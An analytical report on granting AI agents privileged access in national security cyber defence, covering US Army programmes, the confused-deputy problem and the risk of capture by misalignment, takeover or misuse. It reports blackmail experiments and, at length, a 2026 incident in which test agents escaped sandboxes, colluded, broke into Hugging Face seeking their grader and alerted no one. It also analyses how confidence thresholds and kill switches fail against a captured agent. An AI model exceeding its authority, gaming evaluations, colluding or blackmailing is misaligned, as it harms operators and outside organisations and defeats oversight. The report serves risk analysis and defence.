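# AI agents with privileged access in national security operations: the risk of capture and how to limit it

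## Defensive AI agents, privileged access and capture

A defensive agent is an AI system that investigates threats on a computer network and can act on them through software tools. Developers usually build one around a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can then read a report, plan a series of steps and write the commands to carry them out. The agent needs privileged access, which is permission to read or change systems that ordinary users cannot, such as accounts, security settings and other people's machines. Some operators also grant response authority, which lets the agent disconnect a machine from the network or lock an account itself instead of only recommending that a person do so.

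Governments, including their militaries, and operators of critical infrastructure are starting to give defensive AI agents privileged access because the agents can act quickly. The risk is capture, where an agent uses its access for aims its operator did not choose, either because the agent's own goals have gone wrong or because somebody else is directing it.

### One alert, from sensor to response

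Most large organisations run their network defence from a security operations centre, or SOC. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from MITRE, an American not-for-profit that runs federally funded research centres, defines a SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Some SOCs serve a single company, while a national SOC works to strengthen the security of a whole country. A charter signed by executives sets out the centre's function, scope and authorities, and entitles its staff to interfere with other people's computers. An AI agent with authority to respond to incidents exercises part of that delegated power.

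In a hypothetical case, a computer in a government department's accounts office starts an administration tool built into its operating system at two in the morning, then tries to log in to a dozen servers. The intruder uses legitimate tools already on the machine, a technique defenders call "living off the land", so there is no malware to find. Security software on the computer records the command, the servers record the login attempts, and the firewall records the connections.

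Those records, or logs, go to a central security information and event management (SIEM) platform. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide from the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), describes how the platform gathers logs from across the network and checks them against detection rules and a baseline of normal activity. If a computer in the accounts department logs in to servers at night, that departs from the baseline, so the platform raises an alert.

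An analyst now has to work out whether the alert is real. She checks whether the IT department had planned maintenance for that night, looks at what else the account has done, and searches for the same pattern on other machines. The logs she relies on may be incomplete. In an example from ASD's ACSC, an organisation collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that hold user accounts, so the platform cannot detect anything that happens on the other two. Over-sensitive rules can also flood analysts with false alarms, and the resulting "alert fatigue" makes them miss real attacks or reach them late. ASD's ACSC judges that too many alerts are a more common problem than too few. The intruder may also be deleting logs to hide the intrusion, as the Chinese state-sponsored campaign known as Volt Typhoon did.

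If the analyst decides that the intrusion is real, she can respond with several kinds of tools, each of which affects the network differently.

Endpoint security software runs on individual computers. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* explains that a defender using its product can isolate a machine, cutting its network connection except for contact with Microsoft's security service. The defender can also block any program that lacks a Microsoft-issued signature, or open a remote shell, which is a command line on somebody else's computer, and run scripts there. Microsoft also lets a defender isolate more than one machine at a time, by searching the whole network for a sign of attack and isolating affected machines from the search results. Isolation can have unintended effects. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V software cuts off every virtual machine on it, and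 some machines that reach the internet through a web proxy may be unable to recover from isolation.

Device management software lets an organisation manage all its laptops, phones and other devices. Microsoft's Intune has a "wipe" command, which removes all data and settings and returns a device to its factory state. IT departments use it when somebody loses a laptop. Most bulk commands, including wipe, can target up to 100 devices at a time, according to Microsoft's *Use bulk device actions*.

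Identity services control who can log in to which systems. An administrator can disable an account and reset its password. If an account in an on-premises directory may be compromised, Microsoft advises resetting the password twice to reduce the risk of attacks that reuse a stolen, scrambled copy of the old one. Disabling the wrong account locks out an employee or, if the account belongs to software, stops whatever depends on that software.

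Firewalls filter the traffic between networks, and a single bad rule can take a building offline or let an intruder in. The *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), set standard procedures for federal civilian agencies. According to SecurityWeek, the containment steps include isolating network segments, updating firewall filtering and closing ports.

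In the imaginary case, the analyst isolates the accounts computer, disables the stolen account and blocks the intruder's address at the firewall. The tool used for each step is also a policy enforcement point, meaning a component that carries out or refuses a requested action. It can still refuse when the request comes from an AI model, because the tool sits outside the model.

### Rules, assistants and agents

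Automated response is older than AI agents. Many SOCs run a second platform, a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), which applies fixed "playbooks" that quarantine a machine, block traffic or revoke credentials when a given event occurs. ASD's ACSC says these platforms can match the speed of attackers who automate their own work, but insists that they never replace human responders. A badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and disrupt services. Still, someone can read a playbook beforehand and list every action it could take.

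An AI assistant can instead recommend actions and leave the analyst to take them. In the accounts-office case, it would collect the logs, write a summary and suggest isolating the machine, and the analyst would isolate it or decline to. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft Security Copilot and Exabeam Copilot among the systems that support phishing triage, threat analysis and incident response.

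An agent that acts chooses each step based on what it has just found. Lazer and colleagues contrast rule-based monitoring, which tests alerts against fixed thresholds, with agentic monitoring, which keeps context between events, widens the search to related users and machines, and fetches more logs when an early finding warrants it. At two in the morning, while staff are asleep, such an agent might check the maintenance calendar, find the same login pattern on a second computer and isolate both machines, without anyone having specified that sequence in advance.

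*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems into four levels of autonomy. A Level 0 system only makes recommendations. A Level 1 system assists a human operator as a copilot. A Level 2 system carries out parts of a workflow by itself but needs approval at critical points, and a Level 3 system works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. These levels describe the authority that designers give a system, not how capable its model is. A copilot and a fully autonomous agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves each action. Lazer and colleagues use a five-level scale that runs from fixed responses to continuous planning and learning, which mixes ability with permission. The four-level scale is more useful for deciding what to allow, because an operator sets permissions directly but has much less control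 over ability. Moving a system from Level 1 to Level 3 may take only a change of settings, which a safety review of the model alone would not reveal.

Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found that agents for defence were less autonomous than agents for attack, often because the defensive agents needed human approval. The agents that organisations run may differ from those in the research literature.

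Agents are less predictable than playbooks. In separate guidance on AI agents, ASD's ACSC and the cyber agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand point out that an agent may take different actions when given identical instructions, which makes its behaviour hard to reproduce or vouch for.

### Why security access is unusually powerful

Many programs hold dangerous permissions, but the holder of security access may be able to see the network, change it, switch off its defences and alter its records. A payroll program can misdirect salaries, but it can do little to the firewall, and someone in the security operations centre may notice if it tries. Security logs show where the valuable systems are and which of them nobody is watching, and the response tools can change those systems. The people who would normally catch an intruder rely on the same logs and tools.

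An attack on the American medical technology company Stryker on 11 March 2026 suggests how much damage attackers can do with this access. SecureWorld's *Iran-Linked Hacktivist Group Hits Stryker in Destructive Wiper Attack* cites an anonymous source who said that the attackers, a group called Handala, got into the company's Intune console and issued ordinary wipe commands, apparently without conventional malware. *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) cites another source who estimated that thousands of devices were affected, while the group itself claimed more than 200,000 systems. The attackers had reason to exaggerate, and both accounts of the method rest on unnamed sources. However, those accounts are consistent with the advice CISA (2026) gave in response, which urged organisations to guard against the misuse of legitimate management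 software and to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping.

An agent's power over records is less visible. ASD's ACSC and its partners note that when someone misuses a trusted agent, the audit logs show a trusted identity doing things it has permission to do, so the misuse looks legitimate and investigators take longer to find it. The person misusing the agent may not need to delete the logs to delay detection.

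Not every defensive agent holds all these powers. On Microsoft's system, for instance, a user needs a particular role to isolate devices and can reach only the device groups an administrator has opened to them. An agent can watch, change, disable and erase because someone granted it each of those rights, often to save trouble later.

### Capture and the confused deputy

Capture can happen in three ways: the agent acts on misaligned aims of its own, an attacker takes it over, or a person entitled to give it orders misuses it.

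An agent is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer or operator did not intend. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they cause restarts. Similarly, if managers in a SOC score an agent on how few alerts remain open, it can improve its score by switching off detection rules. Neither failure requires an attacker. A model that deliberately works against its operator and conceals it would be more alarming, and that possibility is why some researchers now treat AI models as potential insider risks.

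In a takeover, an outsider gains control of an agent whose aims may be sound. The outsider might steal the agent's credentials, tamper with a component it relies on, or use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them as if they came from its operator. The agencies describe the result as an insider threat, in which the agent uses its legitimate access to steal data or disable defences while appearing to work normally.

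Someone who can already give an agent instructions can misuse it without breaking in. The agencies describe a hypothetical case in which a malicious employee asks an update agent to install a security patch on all machines and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has broad permission to write files and nothing checks whether the employee is allowed to delete logs.

An honest mistake differs from capture. An agent that isolates a hospital server after a false alarm may do as much damage as sabotage would, but it is still working towards the operator's goal, and better data or a correction from staff may fix the mistake. A captured agent may keep working against the correction.

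The patch request is an example of the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which a trusted program uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

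Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part that wrote debugging output had been correct when its programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler an extra permission. As Hardy puts it, the compiler "serves two masters". It drew authority from both the customer and the company, and could not indicate which authority it was using for which file. His remedy was to replace file names with "capabilities", tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The customer could then give the compiler only rights that the customer already had.

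A defensive agent is in a worse position than the compiler. Its authority comes from the operator, but much of what it reads comes from the attacker, including emails, file names and the text inside log entries. The compiler at least received a file name as a file name, whereas a language model receives its instructions and the material it analyses as one stream of text and has to infer which is which. So even good evidence about a model's own aims leaves two of the three routes to capture open.

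### How much danger does official access add?

Whether to grant an agent this access depends on a comparison with what would happen otherwise, and informed people can disagree about it.

One view is that official access adds little to the danger from a capable misaligned AI. A model skilled enough to do serious harm on purpose could break into networks the way human intruders do. The Stryker attackers, for example, apparently reached an administrator's console from outside. If this view is right, withholding permissions from defensive agents weakens the defence and does little to stop a misaligned AI.

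However, breaking in takes many steps, each of which can raise an alert. An agent with official access already has what an intruder is trying to get, and its actions look like routine work. Some networks also have few or no outside connections, so being granted access may be the only practical way in. The argument about a highly skilled AI also doesn't apply to takeover or misuse, where a human can supply both the skill and the bad intent. Official access would therefore add least for a very capable model facing a poorly defended network, and most for a less capable model on a network that is otherwise hard to enter.

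Defensive agents also have real benefits. Attackers automate, analysts get more false alarms than they can handle, and Lazer and colleagues put the worldwide shortage of security staff at close to four million. But fixed playbooks already provide some of the speed that agents offer, so an agent should be compared with a well-run playbook and a person on call. The agent's advantage is in handling attacks that no playbook anticipated, which are also the cases where its judgement is hardest to check beforehand.

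ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The power to isolate a defence ministry's servers hardly seems low-risk. But the agencies support their advice with scenarios, which cannot establish how often capture would happen or how many attacks a slower defence would let through. Someone who thinks capture is rare and fast attacks are common could accept all the scenarios and still deploy an agent with that power.

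## What governments are letting the agents do

AI agents already search the US Army's network for intruders every day, and the Army is paying two companies to build a prototype that could both find attacks and respond to them. The general who commands the Army's cyber forces said in October 2026 that a human was still "in the loop" for all of the agents' work. The Army has not yet decided how much authority agents should have to respond to attacks.

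### The April 2026 exercise

On 27 April 2026 the Army invited executives from 14 technology companies to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants. In the scenario, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has become a cyber war by 2027. The enemy's AI attacks Army networks in waves and adapts to their defences faster than people can respond.

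Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the event as a free-form seminar. Each executive suggested ways to handle the conflict, and military officers and officials then asked questions. Nobody simulated the fighting move by move, so the exercise could produce ideas but not test whether agents would defend a network better than people. Some of the companies also had something to sell. Amazon Web Services took part in April, and in October the Army chose it to help build the response agent.

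Brandon Pugh, principal cyber adviser to the secretary of the Army, told reporters after the exercise that the Army was already good at using AI to detect intrusions and now wanted AI that could respond to them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said the command had to work out how much risk to accept from agents. His staff began work on a "risk continuum", a policy that could give agents more freedom in wartime than in peacetime.

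Such a policy would complicate a safety review, because a reviewer who looked only at the peacetime settings would miss the most dangerous ones. An agent might need approval for each action in peacetime but not once a crisis starts, when an enemy would have the strongest reason to take it over. Eubank also told reporters that the Army was in the "very nascent stage" of working out how to defend its own AI, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*.

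AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that Pugh's office narrowed its list of about 20 possible capabilities to three projects. Project Griffin would respond to attacks. A second project would let the Army's existing detection system, Panoptic Junction, take action, and would add agents that deceive intruders. The third would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and its vendors.

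### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026, with about eight to ten civilians and service members, to build its own agents. Each agent gets a work role that a person could hold, such as data engineer or host analyst. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force* reported in August that the command had 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" searching the Defense Department's network every day.

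Defenders call this kind of search "hunting". The hunter looks through logs and individual computers for intruders that automatic alerts have missed. This requires wide permission to read but no permission to change anything. Eubank said in August that humans remained responsible for all risk and that the command had not let any agent take on risk for itself.

By October the task force had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents. An agent first practises in a sandbox, a closed test environment. People check its work, retrain it when it makes mistakes, and over time let it work on the Army's part of the live network. A governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may continue a task unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

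Eubank said that none of the agents had "strayed" so far, and credited the command's tight limits on what they may do. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the command intends to reduce those limits step by step as the agents learn. The good record covers about six months at most and rests on the commander's own account. It is also weak evidence of how the agents would behave with more freedom, because they were closely supervised, and an agent that behaved well only because people were checking its work would have the same record.

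The command has avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable models that companies sell. Eubank cited the cost of running them and a lack of AI governance. Evidence about how frontier models behave, whether reassuring or alarming, may therefore not apply to the Army's current agents. That evidence would become more relevant if Griffin's contractors built on such models.

### Panoptic Junction and its 90 percent success rate

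Panoptic Junction is older than the task force. Army Cyber Command began piloting it in April 2024. The system analyzes how a network's components fit together and uses current threat intelligence to prioritize which weaknesses to monitor. SC Media's *New Army Cyber Command AI tool shows promise in bolstering Pentagon network* reported early claims that it had made network operations more efficient and improved the detection of hostile activity. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reported that the prototype had an 87 percent success rate at detecting malicious activity and that the Army was moving it into a 12-month production pilot. In October 2026, Pugh put the rate at roughly 90 percent, according to The Vanguard USA.

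That number alone can't show whether it would be safe to act on the system's alarms automatically. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a system examines 100,000 events a day and that 10 of them belong to an attack. If it detects 90 percent of malicious events, it finds 9. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless events, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

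9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9 percent.

Those alarms would waste a lot of an analyst's time, and an agent with authority to act on each one could disrupt legitimate work a thousand times a day. For even half of the alarms to be real, the system could wrongly flag at most about one in 11,000 harmless events. The Army's 90 percent figure came without a false-alarm rate, the number most needed to decide how much authority an agent should have to respond.

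### How Project Griffin would act on an alert

The Army wants Project Griffin to separate real threats from false alarms and respond to the real ones. Its central component is the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). In an August 2026 notice to industry, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the Army asked for a system that can automatically isolate computers or block hostile traffic through security tools it already has. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* gives more details from the solicitation.

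Suppose the accounts-office computer from the earlier example belonged to the Army. Network sensors raise alerts about its night-time logins, and IRON receives the alerts in near real time. It then looks at the context to judge whether the threat is real. It might find that nobody had scheduled maintenance and that the account had never logged in to those servers before.

IRON next compares its judgement with "confidence thresholds" that determine how strongly it may respond. Human administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit these thresholds. They might let IRON block a connection temporarily when it is 70 percent confident, but require 95 percent before it isolates a computer. The solicitation lists seven functions for now, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities.

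If the case passes the threshold for isolation, IRON sends a command to a policy enforcement point, such as Microsoft Defender or Tychon, a system for managing computers, which cuts off the machine. IRON also creates or updates a service ticket for each action so that people can trace what happened. Administrators would have an "undo" function to reverse its commands and a "master kill switch" to stop pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels within seconds.

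The enforcement point is a weaker safeguard here than it may seem. The US National Security Agency's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar* separates the component that makes a decision from the one that enforces it. In one of its examples, the decision point detects an anomaly in a user's access pattern and instructs the enforcement point to end the connection. IRON would apparently make the decisions, and Microsoft Defender would enforce them. Defender could refuse a command that IRON had no permission to give, but it would not normally check again whether the accounts computer was compromised, so it would not catch a mistaken command that IRON was permitted to give.

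The thresholds have a similar weakness. If the same model investigates the alert and supplies the confidence score, an intruder who fools the model also gets past the threshold. A captured agent could isolate a machine just by reporting 95 percent confidence. The threshold would constrain the agent only if something outside the model checked the score against evidence.

The kill switch and undo function would help most if people noticed a problem quickly. The switch stops pending actions, but a fast agent may already have finished many others. Undoing a firewall block restores the connection, but it can't deliver an order that failed to arrive during the block.

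Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, told companies when he presented the project in August that if an adversary attacked the agents themselves, the Army would have made its network easier to attack. He called the July incident in which an OpenAI model attacked the machine learning company Hugging Face a "reality check".

### The awards and what has followed

The solicitation drew 108 submissions. The Army cut the field to ten companies and then to two, and planned to make the awards on 16 October. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* reports that the Army named the winners on 26 October: Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology contractor. The two share a pilot worth $2.6 million.

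*Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that World Wide Technology is working with Crogl to connect AI agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. One of its vice presidents called the work a prototype and said the company was doing similar work for the US Air Force. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* adds that a new office for cyber warfare will manage the pilot, and Eubank has said that his command's Task Force Secure will run the finished capability.

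The awards pay for development and don't by themselves authorize an agent to isolate anything. MeriTalk reports that Pugh told an October conference the response could be autonomous "within prescribed parameters of a human operator", or could happen together with one. In the first case, a person sets limits beforehand and the agent acts alone within them. In the second, a person may take part in each response. In October the Army was still working out which actions to permit, and Eubank said the question was whether humans were ready to let the agent act.

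### Other American programmes

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs networks and other technology for the Pentagon. Brian Hermann, its acquisition executive for cyber, wants to automate 75 to 80 percent of what a defensive cyber operator does each day. He has also argued, as MeriTalk reports, that automation can't always wait for a person when adversaries are using AI.

The percentage is a share of the workload and doesn't show how much authority the agents would have. Much of an analyst's day goes on reading alerts that turn out to be harmless, and an agent could do that without permission to change any settings. But Hermann does want to give AI more authority over time. At first, an AI system would write rules for responding to attacks and people would approve them. Later, some rules would take effect as soon as the system wrote them.

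An agent that writes a bad rule for isolating computers can do more damage than one that wrongly isolates a single computer, because the rule may cut off every machine that matches until somebody withdraws it. Hermann said the department was not ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale. It first had to be confident that adversaries had not hijacked or poisoned the systems, and it still had to bring its data together.

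US Cyber Command, which directs military operations in cyberspace, and the NSA have a joint task force to assess how to use commercial AI models safely on their most highly classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* relays this from a Politico report that relied on three unnamed people. Agents may not get response authority on those networks, but a foreign intelligence service would value even an agent's read-only access.

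Soldiers are also helping to build agents for narrower jobs. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force builds tools with military units, using GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, and other systems. The task force's leader said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* that one agent developed with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Army Cyber Command has two other tools, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, that let analysts query huge collections of network data in ordinary language. According to the command's own account, *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), the tools identify a threat and the soldier decides how to intercept it.

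Companies make stronger claims about what they have sold to the government. Wraithwatch (2026) announced a $30 million contract to deploy an autonomous defence system across several unnamed federal agencies with national security missions. The contract is worth more than ten times as much as the Griffin pilot. In its press release, Wraithwatch promises that the system "deploys defensive mitigations at machine speed", which suggests response authority. Elsewhere in the release, it describes software that generates plans for fixing problems, which an assistant could do. The announcement is therefore poor evidence of what the agencies will let the software do, though it is a good indication that Wraithwatch won a contract.

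A security agent may also look for vulnerabilities without having any role in responding to attacks. Seekr (2026) announced an Army contract for agents that look for vulnerabilities in missile systems. The agents' findings would be valuable to an enemy, but the announcement does not describe any power to disconnect or reconfigure the systems.

### The case for speed

Supporters of response authority argue that people will soon be unable to keep up. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the Air Force's cyber forces, said in August 2026 that AI agents have cut the time needed for reconnaissance and building attack tools from months or years to minutes and seconds. ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks* gives no measurements to support this claim. The claim is also about preparing an attack, while the value of automatic isolation depends more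 on how quickly an intruder moves after getting in.

The cost and scale of AI attacks are better measured. Shahriar and colleagues describe a test of ARTEMIS, a system of up to eight coordinated agents, on a working network of about 8,000 computers. It came second overall and beat nine of ten human professionals. It cost roughly $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a human tester. An earlier agent, tested in 2024, exploited 87 percent of a set of publicly known software flaws at about $8.80 each. Models have improved since then, so the older result probably understates what attackers can do now.

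Low costs matter because they let an attacker create more work than a team of people can handle. If 1,000 alerts arrive at once and 20 analysts each take ten minutes to investigate one, the last alert will wait more than eight hours. The defender could halve the delay by hiring 20 more analysts, but the attacker could restore it by running twice as many agents. An agent that isolated each suspicious computer immediately would remove the queue. Isolating a computer by mistake can usually be undone, unlike the theft of secrets.

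This is a strong argument for using AI, but much of it also supports an agent that only investigates. If agents did the research and the 20 analysts needed one minute to approve each response, the last alert would wait 50 minutes instead of eight hours. Letting agents respond without approval would save only those 50 minutes. Whether that is worth the added risk depends on how far an intruder could get in that time, and on whether a fixed playbook could isolate the most obvious cases without an AI model.

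The Army's reports of faster work also come from agents under human supervision. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. The claim is impressive, but it concerns analysis and doesn't show that waiting for human approval was slowing the Army down. A trial that measured how long people took to approve a response, and what intruders did in the meantime, would better inform a decision about whether to remove the approval step.

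### What a human in the loop does

Eubank told the same October conference that all of the agents' work had a human in the loop. He also said that every machine team checked in with its human team daily and that people checked the agents' work. "Human in the loop" could therefore mean that a person approves each action beforehand or reviews the day's work afterwards. A daily review may be enough for hunting, since a wrong conclusion does little harm until somebody acts on it. It would be too late for an agent that isolated computers, because the disruption would already have happened.

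A statistic about security research is similarly ambiguous. Shahriar and colleagues found that 85.7 percent of defensive systems and 100 percent of offensive ones could execute some actions autonomously. The two groups are distributed very differently across the survey's four levels of autonomy, although these figures alone make them look almost equally autonomous.

| Level of autonomy | Defensive systems (35) | Offensive systems (47) |
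|---|---:|---:|
| 0: recommends only | 5 | 0 |
| 1: assists a human operator | 15 | 3 |
| 2: acts, with approval at critical points | 10 | 5 |
| 3: works from start to finish almost alone | 5 | 39 |

The survey counts every system from Level 1 upwards as able to execute some actions, so its 85.7 percent figure includes 15 copilots. By coincidence, the same share of defensive systems are below Level 3 and keep some form of human approval. The other 14.3 percent work almost alone, compared with 83 percent of offensive systems.

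Griffin could be at Level 2 or Level 3, depending on the permissions the Army chooses. Either way, it would be responding to attacks, the part of defence that researchers have studied least. Shahriar and colleagues found 27 papers on agents that detect attacks and only 6 on agents that respond to them. They say fully autonomous response is rare because quarantining a computer can cause disruption.

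## Whether an agent would misuse its access on its own

An agent could misuse its access even if no outsider or dishonest employee was involved. In tests during 2026, AI agents repeatedly exceeded their authority to finish a task, and some broke into real organisations. None of these agents was defending a network at the time, so this is only indirect evidence about defensive agents.

### The insider-risk argument

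Governments already run programmes to stop employees from misusing their access. In a June 2026 policy memorandum, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue that those programmes should cover AI models too. They wrote it for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

The US government defines an insider threat as the risk that someone will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The definition therefore covers harm done without bad intent.

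The Pentagon has put AI models on classified networks. Its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users, who can build agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Pistillo and colleagues point out that access can also include a "special understanding" of an organisation and its weaknesses. An agent that searches a network for intruders, as the Army's agents do, would gain that understanding even without permission to change anything.

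Models can also take damaging actions. In experiments they have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Some secretly gained access to restricted tools, lied about what they had done or tried to disable the systems that monitored them. The memorandum matches these behaviours to the kinds of harm human insiders cause. For a defensive agent, the closest human precedent may be Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who had legitimate control of the city's fibre-optic network and denied the city administrative control over parts of it.

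Most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not apply to an AI model that misuses its access. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that models could pose a greater risk than employees, because the government at least screens and monitors its employees. They want the government to test and monitor models in a similar way.

The argument about the rules is convincing, but it depends on a very broad definition. A faulty backup program with administrator rights also fits that definition, because it has authorised access and can unwittingly do damage. Covering that program in the rules would be sensible, but it wouldn't show how often backup programs destroy data. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in a contrived experiment won't necessarily misbehave in real use. An official deciding how much authority to give an agent needs to know how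 likely misuse is, and under what conditions.

### How agents differ from staff

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That is a fair description of the damage, since a command to wipe a department's laptops destroys the same data whether an employee or an agent sends it. But agents differ from employees in ways that affect how an organisation could predict or prevent the damage.

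If one of a department's 100 analysts turns against it, the others probably won't, because they have different loyalties and habits. But 100 AI agents may all be copies of one model, so circumstances that lead one to exceed its authority could lead the rest to do so as well. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the same model.

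Agents also work faster. In that attack, they went from running commands on one server to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, so a daily check of their work could have come too late.

An investigator deciding whether to clear someone for secret work can ask about debts, foreign contacts and past conduct. A model has no such personal history, although its developer has records of its training. When OpenAI reviewed such records after the July attack, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on. A government that buys a model may never see them. Some deterrents that work on employees, such as the fear of prison, may not work on models either. In July, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs.

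On the other hand, a model is much easier to test than a human analyst. A developer can put it through the same crisis a thousand times, erasing its memory after each attempt, change one instruction at a time, and read the reasoning it writes as it works. The results can mislead if the model recognises the test. Even so, repeated testing is the main advantage agents have over staff, and an operator who treats an agent simply as a new employee would lose it.

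### The blackmail experiments of 2025

The best-known evidence on AI insiders is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which researchers gave 16 models from several developers an ordinary business goal and access to email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

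The researchers had deliberately closed off the easier ways for the model to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few months later, seldom if ever behaved this way in the same kind of scenario, although it often recognised that the scenario was a test.

These blackmail rates are therefore a poor guide to what current models would do, but they show that a model can use information it reads at work against its operator without being asked. The 2026 evidence is more useful for judging a defensive agent, because nobody set up the most serious incidents to tempt the agents into misbehaving.

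### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and was not supposed to have internet access or contact with the others. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work.

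Each agent had instructions to use one particular flaw, but some tasks were apparently impossible to complete that way. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigation found that about 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers, obtained some of its internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

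The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test would score them. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that a scoring program would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating. Hugging Face seemed to them a likely place to find details of this program. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer. OpenAI wasn't running the check they expected, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

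Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models had not explicitly been hacking and may not even have considered their work cheating. METR's later reading of the agents' reasoning contradicts this. One agent noted that the user "only authorizes target server", and another justified continuing because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its assignment.

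Some agents held back. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity, another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a hacked account. But these scruples rarely changed what the agents did. No agent tried to alert a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it. One agent found exposed credentials but reasoned that reporting them wasn't its task.

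OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. On 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access to an internal service. It fixed the problems it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

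METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR didn't catch the model lying but said it might not have noticed. Its counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than its findings about how often agents tried to deceive people.

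### Would normal safeguards have prevented it?

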